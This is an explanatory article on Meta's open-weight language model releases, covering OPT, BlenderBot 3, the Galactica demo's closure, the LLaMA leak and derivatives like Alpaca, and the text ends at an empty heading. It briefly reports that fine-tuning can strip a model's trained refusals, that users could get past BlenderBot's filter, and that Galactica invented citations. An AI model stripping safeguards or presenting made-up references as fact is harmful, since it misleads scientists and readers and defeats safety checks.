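# Meta's open-weight AI releases, from Galactica to Llama 4 and after

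## What it means to release a model's weights

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, develops large language models, which are AI systems that write text in reply to text. From 2022 to 2025 it let outsiders download many of them, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, kept its strongest models on its own servers. In November 2022 Meta closed the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, within three days. A few months later LLaMA, which Meta had meant only for researchers, leaked. Meta then released Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 for anyone to download. In July 2025 it said it would be careful about what it open-sourced, and in April 2026 it withheld a new model, Muse Spark. In October 2026 it released an open version and kept its stronger models closed.

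Decisions about releasing weights matter for AI safety because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. But a well-known argument for releasing models early depends on fixing them afterwards.

### What a download contains

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Many models share the same outline of the calculation, called the architecture, but differ in their weights. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model's predictions fit the text it trains on. They contain everything the model has learned, so anyone who has them and the code to run the architecture has the model.

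A model's weights cost much more to make than to copy. Meta's OPT-175B has 175 billion parameters. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta trained it on 992 of Nvidia's A100 processors and had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because hardware failed. At two bytes per parameter, the precision Meta used, the weights take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running the model is harder, since it takes five 80-gigabyte processors just to hold the weights in memory. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 gigabytes, which a good home computer can hold.

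*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes what people can do once they have a model's weights. They can run the model on their own hardware, so a hospital, for example, can use it without sending patients' records to anyone else. They can modify it, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or quantization (storing each number less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine). They can also share copies, using peer-to-peer networks if the developer objects. Fine-tuning can improve a model's performance in a neglected language, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into it.

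A hosted model, such as ChatGPT, runs only on servers that its developer controls. The developer can log what users ask, block an account, put a filter in front of the model or replace the model overnight. It loses most of this control when it releases the weights. It can stop further downloads, with the help of the sites that distribute the files, but it cannot revoke existing copies. Open-weight models "come with no undo button", as the Centre for Future Generations puts it in *Beyond the binary*. By default, the developer also cannot see what people do with the models. Some people use open models through companies that host them, such as Together or Amazon's Bedrock service, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer could arrange some monitoring with such hosts. It cannot do this for a model on somebody's own machine. Users can modify some hosted models too. OpenAI lets customers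 fine-tune some of its models through its servers, and this can also weaken safety training.

Meta has often called its Llama models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects. The Initiative has since written a definition for AI, which requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, as ADMIN Magazine reported in *Open Source AI Definition Now Available*. *The Open Source AI Definition* also requires open-source weights to come with the code that produced them and information about the training data. With the weights alone, someone can change a model but can't trace how it was produced. The Initiative also objects to Llama's license. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, about Llama 2, it accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some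 users under some conditions", and it repeated the complaint about Llama 3 in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. "Open-weight" is a weaker claim that fits every Llama model from Llama 2 to Llama 4, because the public can download the weights, regardless of the license terms.

### The range of release forms

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges developers' release options by how much of a system outsiders can access. At one end, a company uses a model internally and shows outsiders little more than a paper, as DeepMind did with Gopher. A hosted demo or app lets anyone type to the model but do little else. An API, or application programming interface, lets outside programmers connect their own software to the hosted model, and the developer can still limit and trace their use.

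Beyond offering an API, a developer can release the weights themselves. It may send them only to applicants it approves, post them for anyone under its own license that rules out certain uses or users, or post them under a standard open-source license with no such conditions. Solaiman divides these releases by whether the training data are released too, as they were with GPT-J, a model from the research collective EleutherAI. A variant that the trade association SIIA (2024) described to the US government also divides them by whether their use is restricted. Both distinctions matter for Llama, since the dispute over it has been about the license as much as the data.

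The biggest change on this range comes when the weights first leave the developer, even if only approved applicants receive them. Solaiman considers such gates an unreliable technical barrier because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot fully check whether someone has forwarded the files. She grants that a gate still slows the spread. Weights can also leak before their planned release. Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) counts LLaMA among the prominent leaks.

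Meta has used most of the range.

| Date | Release | Form |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | OPT | Weights up to 66 billion parameters for anyone; OPT-175B on application |
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | Hosted demo; two smaller sizes as weights for anyone, the largest on application |
| November 2022 | Galactica | Hosted demo, closed within three days, beside downloadable weights |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights on application, for research only; leaked in March |
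| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights for anyone who accepts Meta's own license |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Weights for anyone who accepts Meta's own license |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Weights for anyone who accepts Meta's own license |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Hosted only; weights withheld |
| October 2026 | Open version of Muse Spark | Downloadable weights; stronger models stay closed |

### Iterative deployment

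The case for releasing models in steps comes mostly from OpenAI, which was the first to release weights this way. In February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because the larger versions wrote more coherently and it worried that people would misuse them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the experiment, explains that a gap between releases leaves time to analyze risks, and that findings on a small model can guide decisions about the next. OpenAI released the larger versions over nine months, publishing the full weights once it had seen no significant misuse.

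In 2020 OpenAI changed how it released its models and offered GPT-3 only through an API. It did so partly for revenue and partly because, as it recalled in a submission to the US government's telecommunications agency (OpenAI, 2024), access to an open model "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's term for releasing successively stronger systems and learning from each. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, the company wrote that it wanted to work this way to minimize situations with only "one shot to get it right". *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) adds that laboratory testing cannot reveal every way people will use or abuse a model. The developer therefore tests what it can, releases the model with safeguards to a slowly widening group, corrects the problems it observes, and applies the lessons to a stronger successor.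 OpenAI says this also gives people and governments time to adjust while the stakes are still fairly low.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post of March 2025, OpenAI argued that how developers should learn about safety depends on whether AI progress is gradual. If AI became transformative in a single jump, developers could only practice for that moment, by treating today's systems with more caution than their powers seem to warrant. If progress is continuous, they make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The post attributes OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 to the first view, which the company says it no longer holds. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting its history. He also thought the post tilted the company toward releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence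 of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He has a point about the history, because the company's 2024 submission presents GPT-2's staged release as a useful experiment, and the release reads there like the first case of iterative deployment rather than an exception to it.

Some of these steps work whether or not the developer keeps control of the model. It can release the weights of a weak model before those of a strong one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Outsiders can study an open model and publish what they find, and the public can get used to it. OpenAI attributes the benefits of iterative deployment to weight releases as well as products.

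A developer needs control of a model to monitor how people use it. OpenAI gives the example of its operation with Microsoft against state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the company argues, those groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. A developer also needs control to make corrections in the sense that hosted developers usually mean, such as suspending a user, tightening a filter, or giving everyone a better model at once. The same is true of halting a model or returning to an earlier version. OpenAI writes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that tests before release are not enough, and that the developer must also monitor the model in use and be able to take either of those steps.

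The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but the faulty one stays in circulation, and people disagree about how much outsiders' fixes make up for that. OpenAI advises developers to do more of the work before releasing weights, by modifying the model in the ways a malicious user feasibly could, including by fine-tuning, and then testing it.

### OPT-175B and BlenderBot 3

Meta came to these questions through its Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, founded in 2013, which regularly published papers and often the code, data and models behind them. Meta's June 2024 post *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* describes more than a decade of "open research". The license terms varied even among the models announced in that post. Meta released Chameleon, which handles images and text, under a research-only license, and AudioSeal, which detects AI-generated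 speech, under a commercial one.

In May 2022, Meta extended the practice of sharing weights to models of GPT-3's size with OPT. At the time, outsiders could query GPT-3 through a paid API but could not inspect its weights. Zhang and colleagues set out to build and share a comparable model so that researchers elsewhere could study why such models produce falsehoods and abuse. OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten standard language tests. The team also published its code and a logbook of the training run, including crashes. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry labs could apply for access to OPT-175B, the largest model, under a non-commercial license.

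Meta gave only researchers access to OPT-175B because of problems reported in the model's paper. The model was more likely to write toxic text than either GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and the team called prompts that triggered such text "trivial to find". They added no protections because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3, and they judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment". They hoped researchers would study the model's faults before broad commercial use. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about GPT-2, but it staged the release over time instead of choosing who could have the model. Meta's restriction covered only the largest model, and anyone could download the 66-billion-parameter version, which Meta had trained on the same text.

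Three months later Meta released BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot descended from OPT-175B that could search the internet and store notes on what a user had told it. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a website where adults in the United States could talk to the chatbot, and a plan for "continual learning" that amounts to iterative deployment. Users could mark each message with a thumb up or down and say what was wrong. With their consent, Meta would publish the conversations, retrain the model on them in batches and release the updated versions. The team argued that paid testers were costly and did not behave like real users.

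Some real users also tried to spoil the data. In a companion experiment, when half of the users were trolls, the error rate of a system trained on their input rose from 4 to 31 percent. Methods that assessed each user's whole record as well as individual messages reduced it to 12 percent. In the first figures from the website, users marked 0.16 percent of the largest model's 9,197 messages as rude or inappropriate. They rated only about 7 percent of its messages, so this figure includes only reported cases and is probably too low.

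The website also had defenses that were separate from the model. The team had trained safe behavior into BlenderBot 2's weights, but this time relied mainly on a second model that checked both the user's message and the bot's reply, along with a list of flagged words and stock answers on subjects such as self-harm. When a check failed, the bot changed the subject. The team's tests suggested that this approach was safer and kept the conversation engaging, although the team admitted that people could still get past the filter.

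That choice suited a hosted chatbot better than a downloadable one. Shuster and colleagues released the 3-billion and 30-billion-parameter weights to anyone and the largest to approved researchers, as with OPT. Anyone running the weights themselves could leave the filter out, and Meta would never receive a thumbs-down from their conversations. Meta could retrain the chatbot on its own website as complaints came in, but copies elsewhere would stay at the August 2022 version unless their owners chose to update them.

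## Galactica: a public demo closed within three days

Three months after BlenderBot 3, Meta again opened a public website for a language model and offered its weights. The new model, Galactica, was for scientists. It came from Papers with Code, a platform for machine-learning research that Meta had bought in 2019, according to the newsletter Interconnects.

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Galactica* that scientists publish more than anyone can read. In May 2022, researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv alone. Search engines find documents, but people still have to read and combine them. The team hoped that a language model trained on the literature could do some of the combining by writing surveys, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request.

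### How the model worked

Meta trained five versions of Galactica, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. GPT-3 and its rivals were trained on at least 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them from unfiltered web text. Galactica's training text had only 106 billion tokens, 83 percent of them from 48 million scientific papers. Most of the rest came from computer code, reference works and databases of proteins and chemical compounds. Because this collection was small, the team trained the models on it a little more than four times over. The models kept improving until the largest began to overfit at the start of the fifth pass, although earlier research had suggested that repetition would hurt performance. The team limited the largest model to 120 billion parameters so that other researchers could run it on a single server.

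Wherever a paper in the text cited another, the team also put the cited paper's title and first author between two special markers. A user could then write a sentence, add the opening marker, and have the model fill in a reference. Galactica generated the title word by word, like the rest of its text, without looking it up anywhere. The team had also tried using a code for each paper instead of its title. Titles led to more accurate citations overall, but the smaller models were more likely to make titles up.

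A second pair of markers enclosed step-by-step working. People who write out a solution usually skip the steps they do in their heads, so those steps are missing from the text a model learns from. The team added about 21,500 worked problems that included them. For calculations a person would do on a calculator, the working contained a short program. In principle, a computer could have run these programs, but in the tests Galactica only predicted their output.

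The results were good for November 2022, though later models have left them far behind.

| Test | Galactica, 120 billion parameters | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out a named equation | 68.2% | GPT-3 49.0%; OPT-175B 8.9% |
| Mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 41.3% | Chinchilla 35.7% |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 20.4% | PaLM 8.8%; Minerva 33.6% |
| PubMedQA, questions on medical research | 77.6% | Previous best 72.2% |
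| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | 26% | OPT-175B 21% |

Chinchilla, from DeepMind, and PaLM, from Google, were general models, and Minerva was a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematics. The comparisons overstate Galactica's strength in places. Its training text included practice questions from PubMedQA, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledged, and Chinchilla beat it in most high-school subjects and in college biology. Galactica achieved its MATH score after being shown five solved examples, without using the special markers for working. With the markers, it scored 16.6 percent.

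The citation tests matter most for what happened next. Given the name of a machine-learning method or dataset, the largest model produced the paper that introduced it 51.9 percent of the time. For concepts from other fields, it did so 69.1 percent of the time. When the team removed a reference from a real paper and asked for the missing one, the model supplied it 36.6 percent of the time. Some of its other answers may have been reasonable alternatives, since only the original reference counted as correct. The best conventional search system scored 30.9, 17.3 and 8.2 percent on the same three tests, and the team concluded that language models could become a better way to explore the literature than search.

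But the scores don't measure how each system fails. A search system picks from an index, so even its wrong answers are real papers, while Galactica could answer with a paper that nobody had written. Taylor and colleagues knew that the model needed more work and called a way of verifying its output "critical for production applications", but they opened the demo without one.

### From Tuesday to Thursday

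The demo opened on 15 November 2022. Visitors could type a request and get a literature review, a wiki article, lecture notes or an answer to a question. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) quoted the website's promise of "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe". MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022) reported that within hours scientists were posting wrong and biased results on social media.

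Meta took the demo down early on Thursday, 17 November, Vice reported. Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback and announced that it had "paused the demo for now". The website had been up for about two days, but the press usually said three, counting Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday.

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, had asked Galactica about subjects he knew. In every case, he wrote, the answer "was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Some of the text cited nonexistent papers and credited them to real researchers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of this kind of AI, judged Galactica's wiki article about him to be 85 percent false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

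Other users deliberately prompted Galactica for nonsense. One got a wiki entry for a fictional research paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and another got an article on the history of bears in space. Galactica also produced racist outputs. Gizmodo reported that a request about linguistic prejudice generated text saying that Black people "don't have a language of their own".

The website had a crude content filter. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that the queries "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing. Someone who studied AIDS could therefore get no help from the demo, while the request about crushed glass went through. The filter seems to have blocked sensitive topics, and such a filter cannot catch a false date or an invented reference.

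### Why invented references mislead scientists

People chatting with a bot rarely expect sources, and they can often judge an answer against their own experience. Readers of science can't repeat most of the experiments they read about, so they rely on references to learn who did the work and where to check it. Few readers check every reference, so an invented one makes an unsupported claim look supported.

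Ars Technica noted that some of Galactica's mistakes, such as a wrong date or animal name, took deep knowledge of the subject to catch, whereas anyone can tell that bears have no history in space. This was awkward for a tool meant to help with information overload, because people who want a summary of an unfamiliar field are the least able to spot mistakes in it.

Black expected the errors to spread as researchers pasted plausible text into their manuscripts and later papers copied the false references. He expected scientists to be cited for work they had never done, and warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes". He also thought that warning users about made-up output was not enough. The demo carried such warnings, but they would be lost when someone copied a paragraph into a paper.

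### The weights stayed public

Meta withdrew only the Galactica demo, although people often say it withdrew Galactica itself. According to the notice that announced the pause, the models were still available to researchers. Twelve days later, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) pointed out in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the code.

The weights are still public. In July 2026 anyone could download the largest model from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models. Its page there, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, showed 701 downloads in the previous month. The models' Creative Commons license, CC BY-NC 4.0, lets people copy and adapt them for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. Researchers have continued to use them. *SciDFM* (2024), which describes another language model for science, compares that model with others, including the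 Galactica versions with 6.7 and 30 billion parameters.

Closing the demo still made Galactica harder to use casually. A student who wanted a quick essay could use a website, but would probably not set up a 120-billion-parameter model on a server. The closure did little to prevent deliberate misuse, since downloaded copies still worked. The model page warns that Galactica is "often prone to hallucination", the usual term for made-up content that a model presents as fact, and advises against using it in products without safeguards.

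### Was Galactica misused or badly presented?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the users. When the demo closed, he wrote that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He argued that Galactica was a demo rather than a finished product, and compared it to a driving assistant, which helps a driver who stays in charge. The AI writer Bouchard agreed that errors should not matter much if a warning tells people not to trust the model blindly, just as schools had learned not to accept Wikipedia as a reference. The Decoder doubted that stopping work on Galactica would solve anything, since researchers could turn to general models that might be even less accurate.

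It is fair to call the crushed-glass article misuse, since its author wanted something absurd and got it, but Black and Marcus did not misuse Galactica. They asked about things they knew, as a careful person would when testing a reference tool, and the answers were wrong. LeCun had also encouraged the use he later called a mistake, writing on launch day that Galactica would turn a typed prompt into "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

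Some critics objected to using any language model as a scientific source, not just to the quality of this one. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that language models have no access to truth, only to the distribution of word forms in their training text. On this view a better Galactica would be no safer as a source, because it would make fewer errors but state them just as fluently. Taylor and colleagues had a partial answer in their finding that the model's recall of equations, reactions and citations improved steadily with size, which is hard to explain if it had learned nothing about science. But their citation tests also showed that a model that has learned a good deal can still be an unreliable reference.

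A year later, Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a statement from Ross Taylor, who had led the research. Taylor wrote that the team had eight people, a tenth of the size of other groups building such models, and that it had "lost situational awareness" under the workload. He said it had released a base model, which lacks the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, "without checks", and had assumed that four disclaimers would be enough. Taylor complained that journalists had queried the model outside its field, but added that "we should have known better".

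He also explained that the team had opened the demo partly to learn what scientists would ask, because those questions would help train a better version. This plan, which Meta also had for BlenderBot 3, was a small example of iterative deployment. The Galactica demo closed before the team could correct anything on it.

### ChatGPT two weeks later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon found that it too gave fluent, confident answers that were false. It still reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to the technology site VentureBeat (2023). Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, told VentureBeat that the gap between what people expected of Galactica and what the research could deliver had been too big. If she is right, the two models differed more in the expectations their makers set than in reliability.

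TechTalks' *Three key takeaways from Meta’s Galactica AI* (2022) had made much the same diagnosis before ChatGPT existed, and its first lesson was to be careful how one presents a model. OpenAI's announcement admitted that ChatGPT could write plausible falsehoods, and Galactica's website had warnings too, but the companies presented their models for different uses. OpenAI invited people to have a conversation, in which a wrong answer is a nuisance. Meta offered scientists help with papers and references, which need to be accurate, so they judged Galactica by its accuracy. Pineau's description of the launch as "low-key" is hard to reconcile with the website's promise about the universe.

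It is less clear that Galactica and ChatGPT were equally reliable. Pineau maintained that Galactica's scientific training made it hallucinate less than other models, but VentureBeat gave no figures, and no one seems to have tested both models on the same questions. Galactica did beat an earlier OpenAI model at recalling equations, but this is weak evidence about how it compared with ChatGPT, especially at writing essays with references.

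Framing probably explains much of the difference in how Galactica and ChatGPT were received, but OpenAI had also prepared its model better for the public. It had trained ChatGPT further on people's judgments of its answers, partly so that it would question false premises and refuse some requests. Galactica had no comparable training. Given the title of an absurd article, a base model tends to continue in the style of such an article. ChatGPT could still invent a reference, but it was less likely to treat an obvious absurdity as true, the kind of failure that made Galactica look ridiculous in screenshots.

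ChatGPT's success did not prove Galactica's critics wrong about the risks to science. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that tracks AI incidents, has since recorded the harm that Black predicted. In one case, described in the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Article Exposes Predatory Scientific Journal* (2026), a professor in Valencia used ChatGPT to write a nonsensical paper, and a medical journal published it. The journal was predatory, and such journals will print almost anything for a fee, so the case is weak evidence about careful journals. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Undermine Scientific Research Integrity* (2026) classes fake citations as a widespread harm that has already happened, although that assessment is machine-written.

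Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta had learned to publish a guide to responsible use with its models, and that today it would "manage the release". Meta's next model, LLaMA, came out in February 2023, and researchers had to fill in a form to get it. Asked why, LeCun pointed to the "vitriol" that followed when Meta made Galactica available to everyone. Meta responded to that anger by restricting LLaMA's weights, although most of it had been about the Galactica website and Meta's claims for it.

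## LLaMA: a research-only release that leaked

Meta announced LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) on 24 February 2023, three months after it closed the Galactica demo. This time it offered no public demo, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that Meta was not yet using the model in its own products. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented LLaMA as a tool for researchers and wrote that the company was "committed to this open model of research".

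### A small model trained on more text

LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) kept close to existing designs and focused on how much text to train a model of a given size on. Researchers at DeepMind had shown in 2022 that, for a fixed training budget, a smaller model trained on more text does better than a larger one trained on less. They recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, or 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters.

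That advice considers only the compute used in training. A model also uses compute each time it runs, and a small model uses less. Touvron and colleagues therefore trained their small models well past the recommended point. They trained the two smaller LLaMA models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. The 7-billion-parameter model saw about 150 tokens per parameter, and its performance was still improving. The largest saw about 21, so only the smaller models departed much from DeepMind's advice.

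The team used only data that anyone could obtain. Two-thirds came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and most of the rest from a second web collection, computer code, Wikipedia and books. GPT-3, PaLM and Chinchilla had been trained partly on private or undocumented collections. Some of LLaMA's data was copyrighted, including books in a collection called Books3, and authors later sued Meta for copying their work to train the model. According to the law firm BakerHostetler, they lost on fair use because they offered no meaningful evidence of harm to the market for their books.

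The paper's best-known result was that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests.

| Test | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 78.1% | 60.5% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| RACE, high-school reading comprehension | 47.2% | 45.5% |
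| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | 46.9% | 43.9% |

Most of these margins are small, and OpenAI already had better models than GPT-3, which dated from 2020. One of them, code-davinci-002, scored 77.4 percent on MMLU. The best LLaMA variant, the largest model briefly trained further on instructions, scored 68.9 percent. Without that extra training, the largest model scored 63.4 percent, behind both Chinchilla and PaLM, possibly because Meta had trained it on far fewer books.

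For people outside large companies, though, the size of the model mattered as much as its scores. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA ran on a single older processor, while OPT-175B needed five newer ones. Hobbyists could therefore run at least the smaller LLaMA models, whereas a leak of OPT-175B would have been useful mainly to people with a server. Bigger models were already public, including Galactica and the 66-billion-parameter OPT, but Touvron and colleagues judged that no earlier open model could compete with Chinchilla or with PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version.

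### How the access gate worked

The LLaMA paper linked to an application form for access to the model. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said access would be granted "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society organizations, and industry research laboratories. Meta said it chose a noncommercial license focused on research to maintain integrity and prevent misuse.

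Approved applicants then received a download link. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), thought that Meta generated a separate link for each person. If so, Meta could probably have identified whose link had leaked, but doing so would not have undone the leak.

All of these controls applied before the download. Afterwards, each recipient had a complete copy that would run on any suitable machine, and only the license prohibited them from sharing it. A single recipient could leak the model by ignoring the license, and each approval added another person who might. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and confirmed that they matched. People who had never applied therefore got the same files as the approved researchers.

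### From the torrent to the takedown notices

On Friday, 3 March, a week after the announcement, LLaMA appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan as a torrent. (Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to Thursday evening.) Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone also submitted a pull request, a proposed change that other users can see, asking Meta to add the torrent link to its own page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes the 4chan post as the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

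Presser started downloading the torrent, but it was going to take more than 16 hours. In the files that had already arrived, he found the leaker's own download link from Meta, apparently left in by accident, and it still worked. He published llama-dl, a short program on GitHub that used the link to download the models much faster.

Meta shut off the link within two hours. Presser copied everything to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads and had llama-dl working again 90 minutes later. The four models totaled about 235 gigabytes, according to the notes shawwn published with the program.

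A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Several researchers told The Verge that they had succeeded in downloading the leaked system and that it was genuine. Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from or whether it was authentic.

On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice against llama-dl. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, lets websites avoid liability for what their users post if they remove material when a copyright owner complains. The contractor had looked at a sample of other users' copies of llama-dl and claimed that most or all of them infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories (project folders).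 The program it removed from Presser's repository fetched the weights, which were stored elsewhere.

Meta also wrote to Hugging Face about a page that hosted LLaMA. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, a member of the site's staff, announced that Hugging Face was investigating and asked Meta and the page's owner to reply, in public if possible. The announcement linked to a second discussion of the matter, which later disappeared.

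Presser filed a counter-notice against the GitHub takedown, arguing that copyright did not cover the material, a question that courts had not settled for model weights. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the content unless the copyright owner sues. GitHub restored llama-dl, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*.

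Meta's notices made LLaMA harder to find for a while, but they could not affect the torrent or existing copies. The license probably had more influence on people who wanted to obey it than on those who did not. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". The general public still had little access to LLaMA, he said, but any malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

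### Alpaca, llama.cpp and Vicuna

LLaMA, like Galactica, was a base model. The Verge wrote that turning such a model into a chatbot requires fine-tuning, which is often difficult. On 6 March, Presser predicted that a clever research group would fine-tune LLaMA this way "within a year or so".

One week later, a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The group started with 175 examples of instructions and answers that people had written. They gave some of these to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and used it to generate 52,000 examples in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on the generated examples, which took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

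Those three hours come to 24 processor-hours, compared with the roughly 82,000 Meta had used to train the model in the first place. The Stanford team could make a chatbot so cheaply because Meta had already done nearly all of the training, and anyone with the leaked weights had the same advantage.

In a blind test, five of the students who built Alpaca compared its answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They were judging their own model, and only on single exchanges. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited. They also found that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has not been true since 1974. The blind test may have shown mainly that Alpaca had learned to write answers that look good.

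Taori and colleagues put up a public demo with a filter for harmful content and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that helps others recognize a model's text. They soon withdrew it because of "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". AI Business' *That Was Fast* reported that the data and training code stayed available, so closing the demo had much the same limits as closing Galactica's. The team had said from the start that people who trained their own version could get around the filter and the watermark. It published its method anyway, arguing that academics needed such a model to study and that the training process was simple enough that releasing the code and data added little risk.

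The team did not publish Alpaca's weights with the announcement because it wanted to ask Meta for guidance first. It prohibited commercial use, partly because of LLaMA's license and partly because OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its output to develop competing models. People who had downloaded LLaMA from a torrent did not face the same pressure to consult Meta.

A free program called llama.cpp let LLaMA run on ordinary computers. It quantized the weights to half a byte each, which shrank the smallest model from about 13 gigabytes to 4. Willison wrote in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that 4 gigabytes of memory was apparently enough for the model to start producing text. The largest model still needed far better hardware, and Stella Biderman, who directed EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people could not run it at all. One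 user quoted in Presser's notes reported running it on a single rented processor for $1.50 an hour.

Vicuna, another chatbot based on LLaMA, soon became a component of other systems. On 19 April, less than eight weeks after Meta announced LLaMA, Willison tried a demo of LLaVA, which joined Vicuna to an image-processing model so that users could ask about pictures (Willison, 2023, *19th April 2023*).

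### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg as the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given its "seemingly minimal protections", and that it appeared not to have done any meaningful risk assessment. They asked for answers by 15 June to nine questions, including how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, whether it had tracked misuse, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API instead.

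The senators wrote that sharing a full model allows kinds of research that closed systems do not, and that limiting AI to a few companies could stifle competition. But their main objection was that an open model, once released, will "always be available to bad actors".

Their evidence that people had already misused LLaMA was thin. They cited people who used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and the closure of the Alpaca demo, which they attributed to its incorrect and troubling answers. A comparison with ChatGPT was more telling, because ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone's son begging for money and LLaMA complied. A fraudster could easily write one such note without help, so the danger was mostly that a model could write thousands, each addressed to a different person.

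The senators also claimed that Meta appeared not to have considered the ethics of a public release. The claim goes too far if it means that Meta ignored the model's faults, because Touvron and colleagues had tested LLaMA for toxic text, stereotypes and falsehoods, and had written that these tests were not enough to understand its risks. But the senators were right about deliberate misuse and the possibility of a leak. The tests measured what the model might produce in ordinary use, not how useful it would be to someone trying to cause harm, and the paper did not discuss what would happen if the weights leaked.

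Zuckerberg declined to discuss the letter with VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI while Congress was deciding how to regulate the field. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator.

### Warnings and hopes in March 2023

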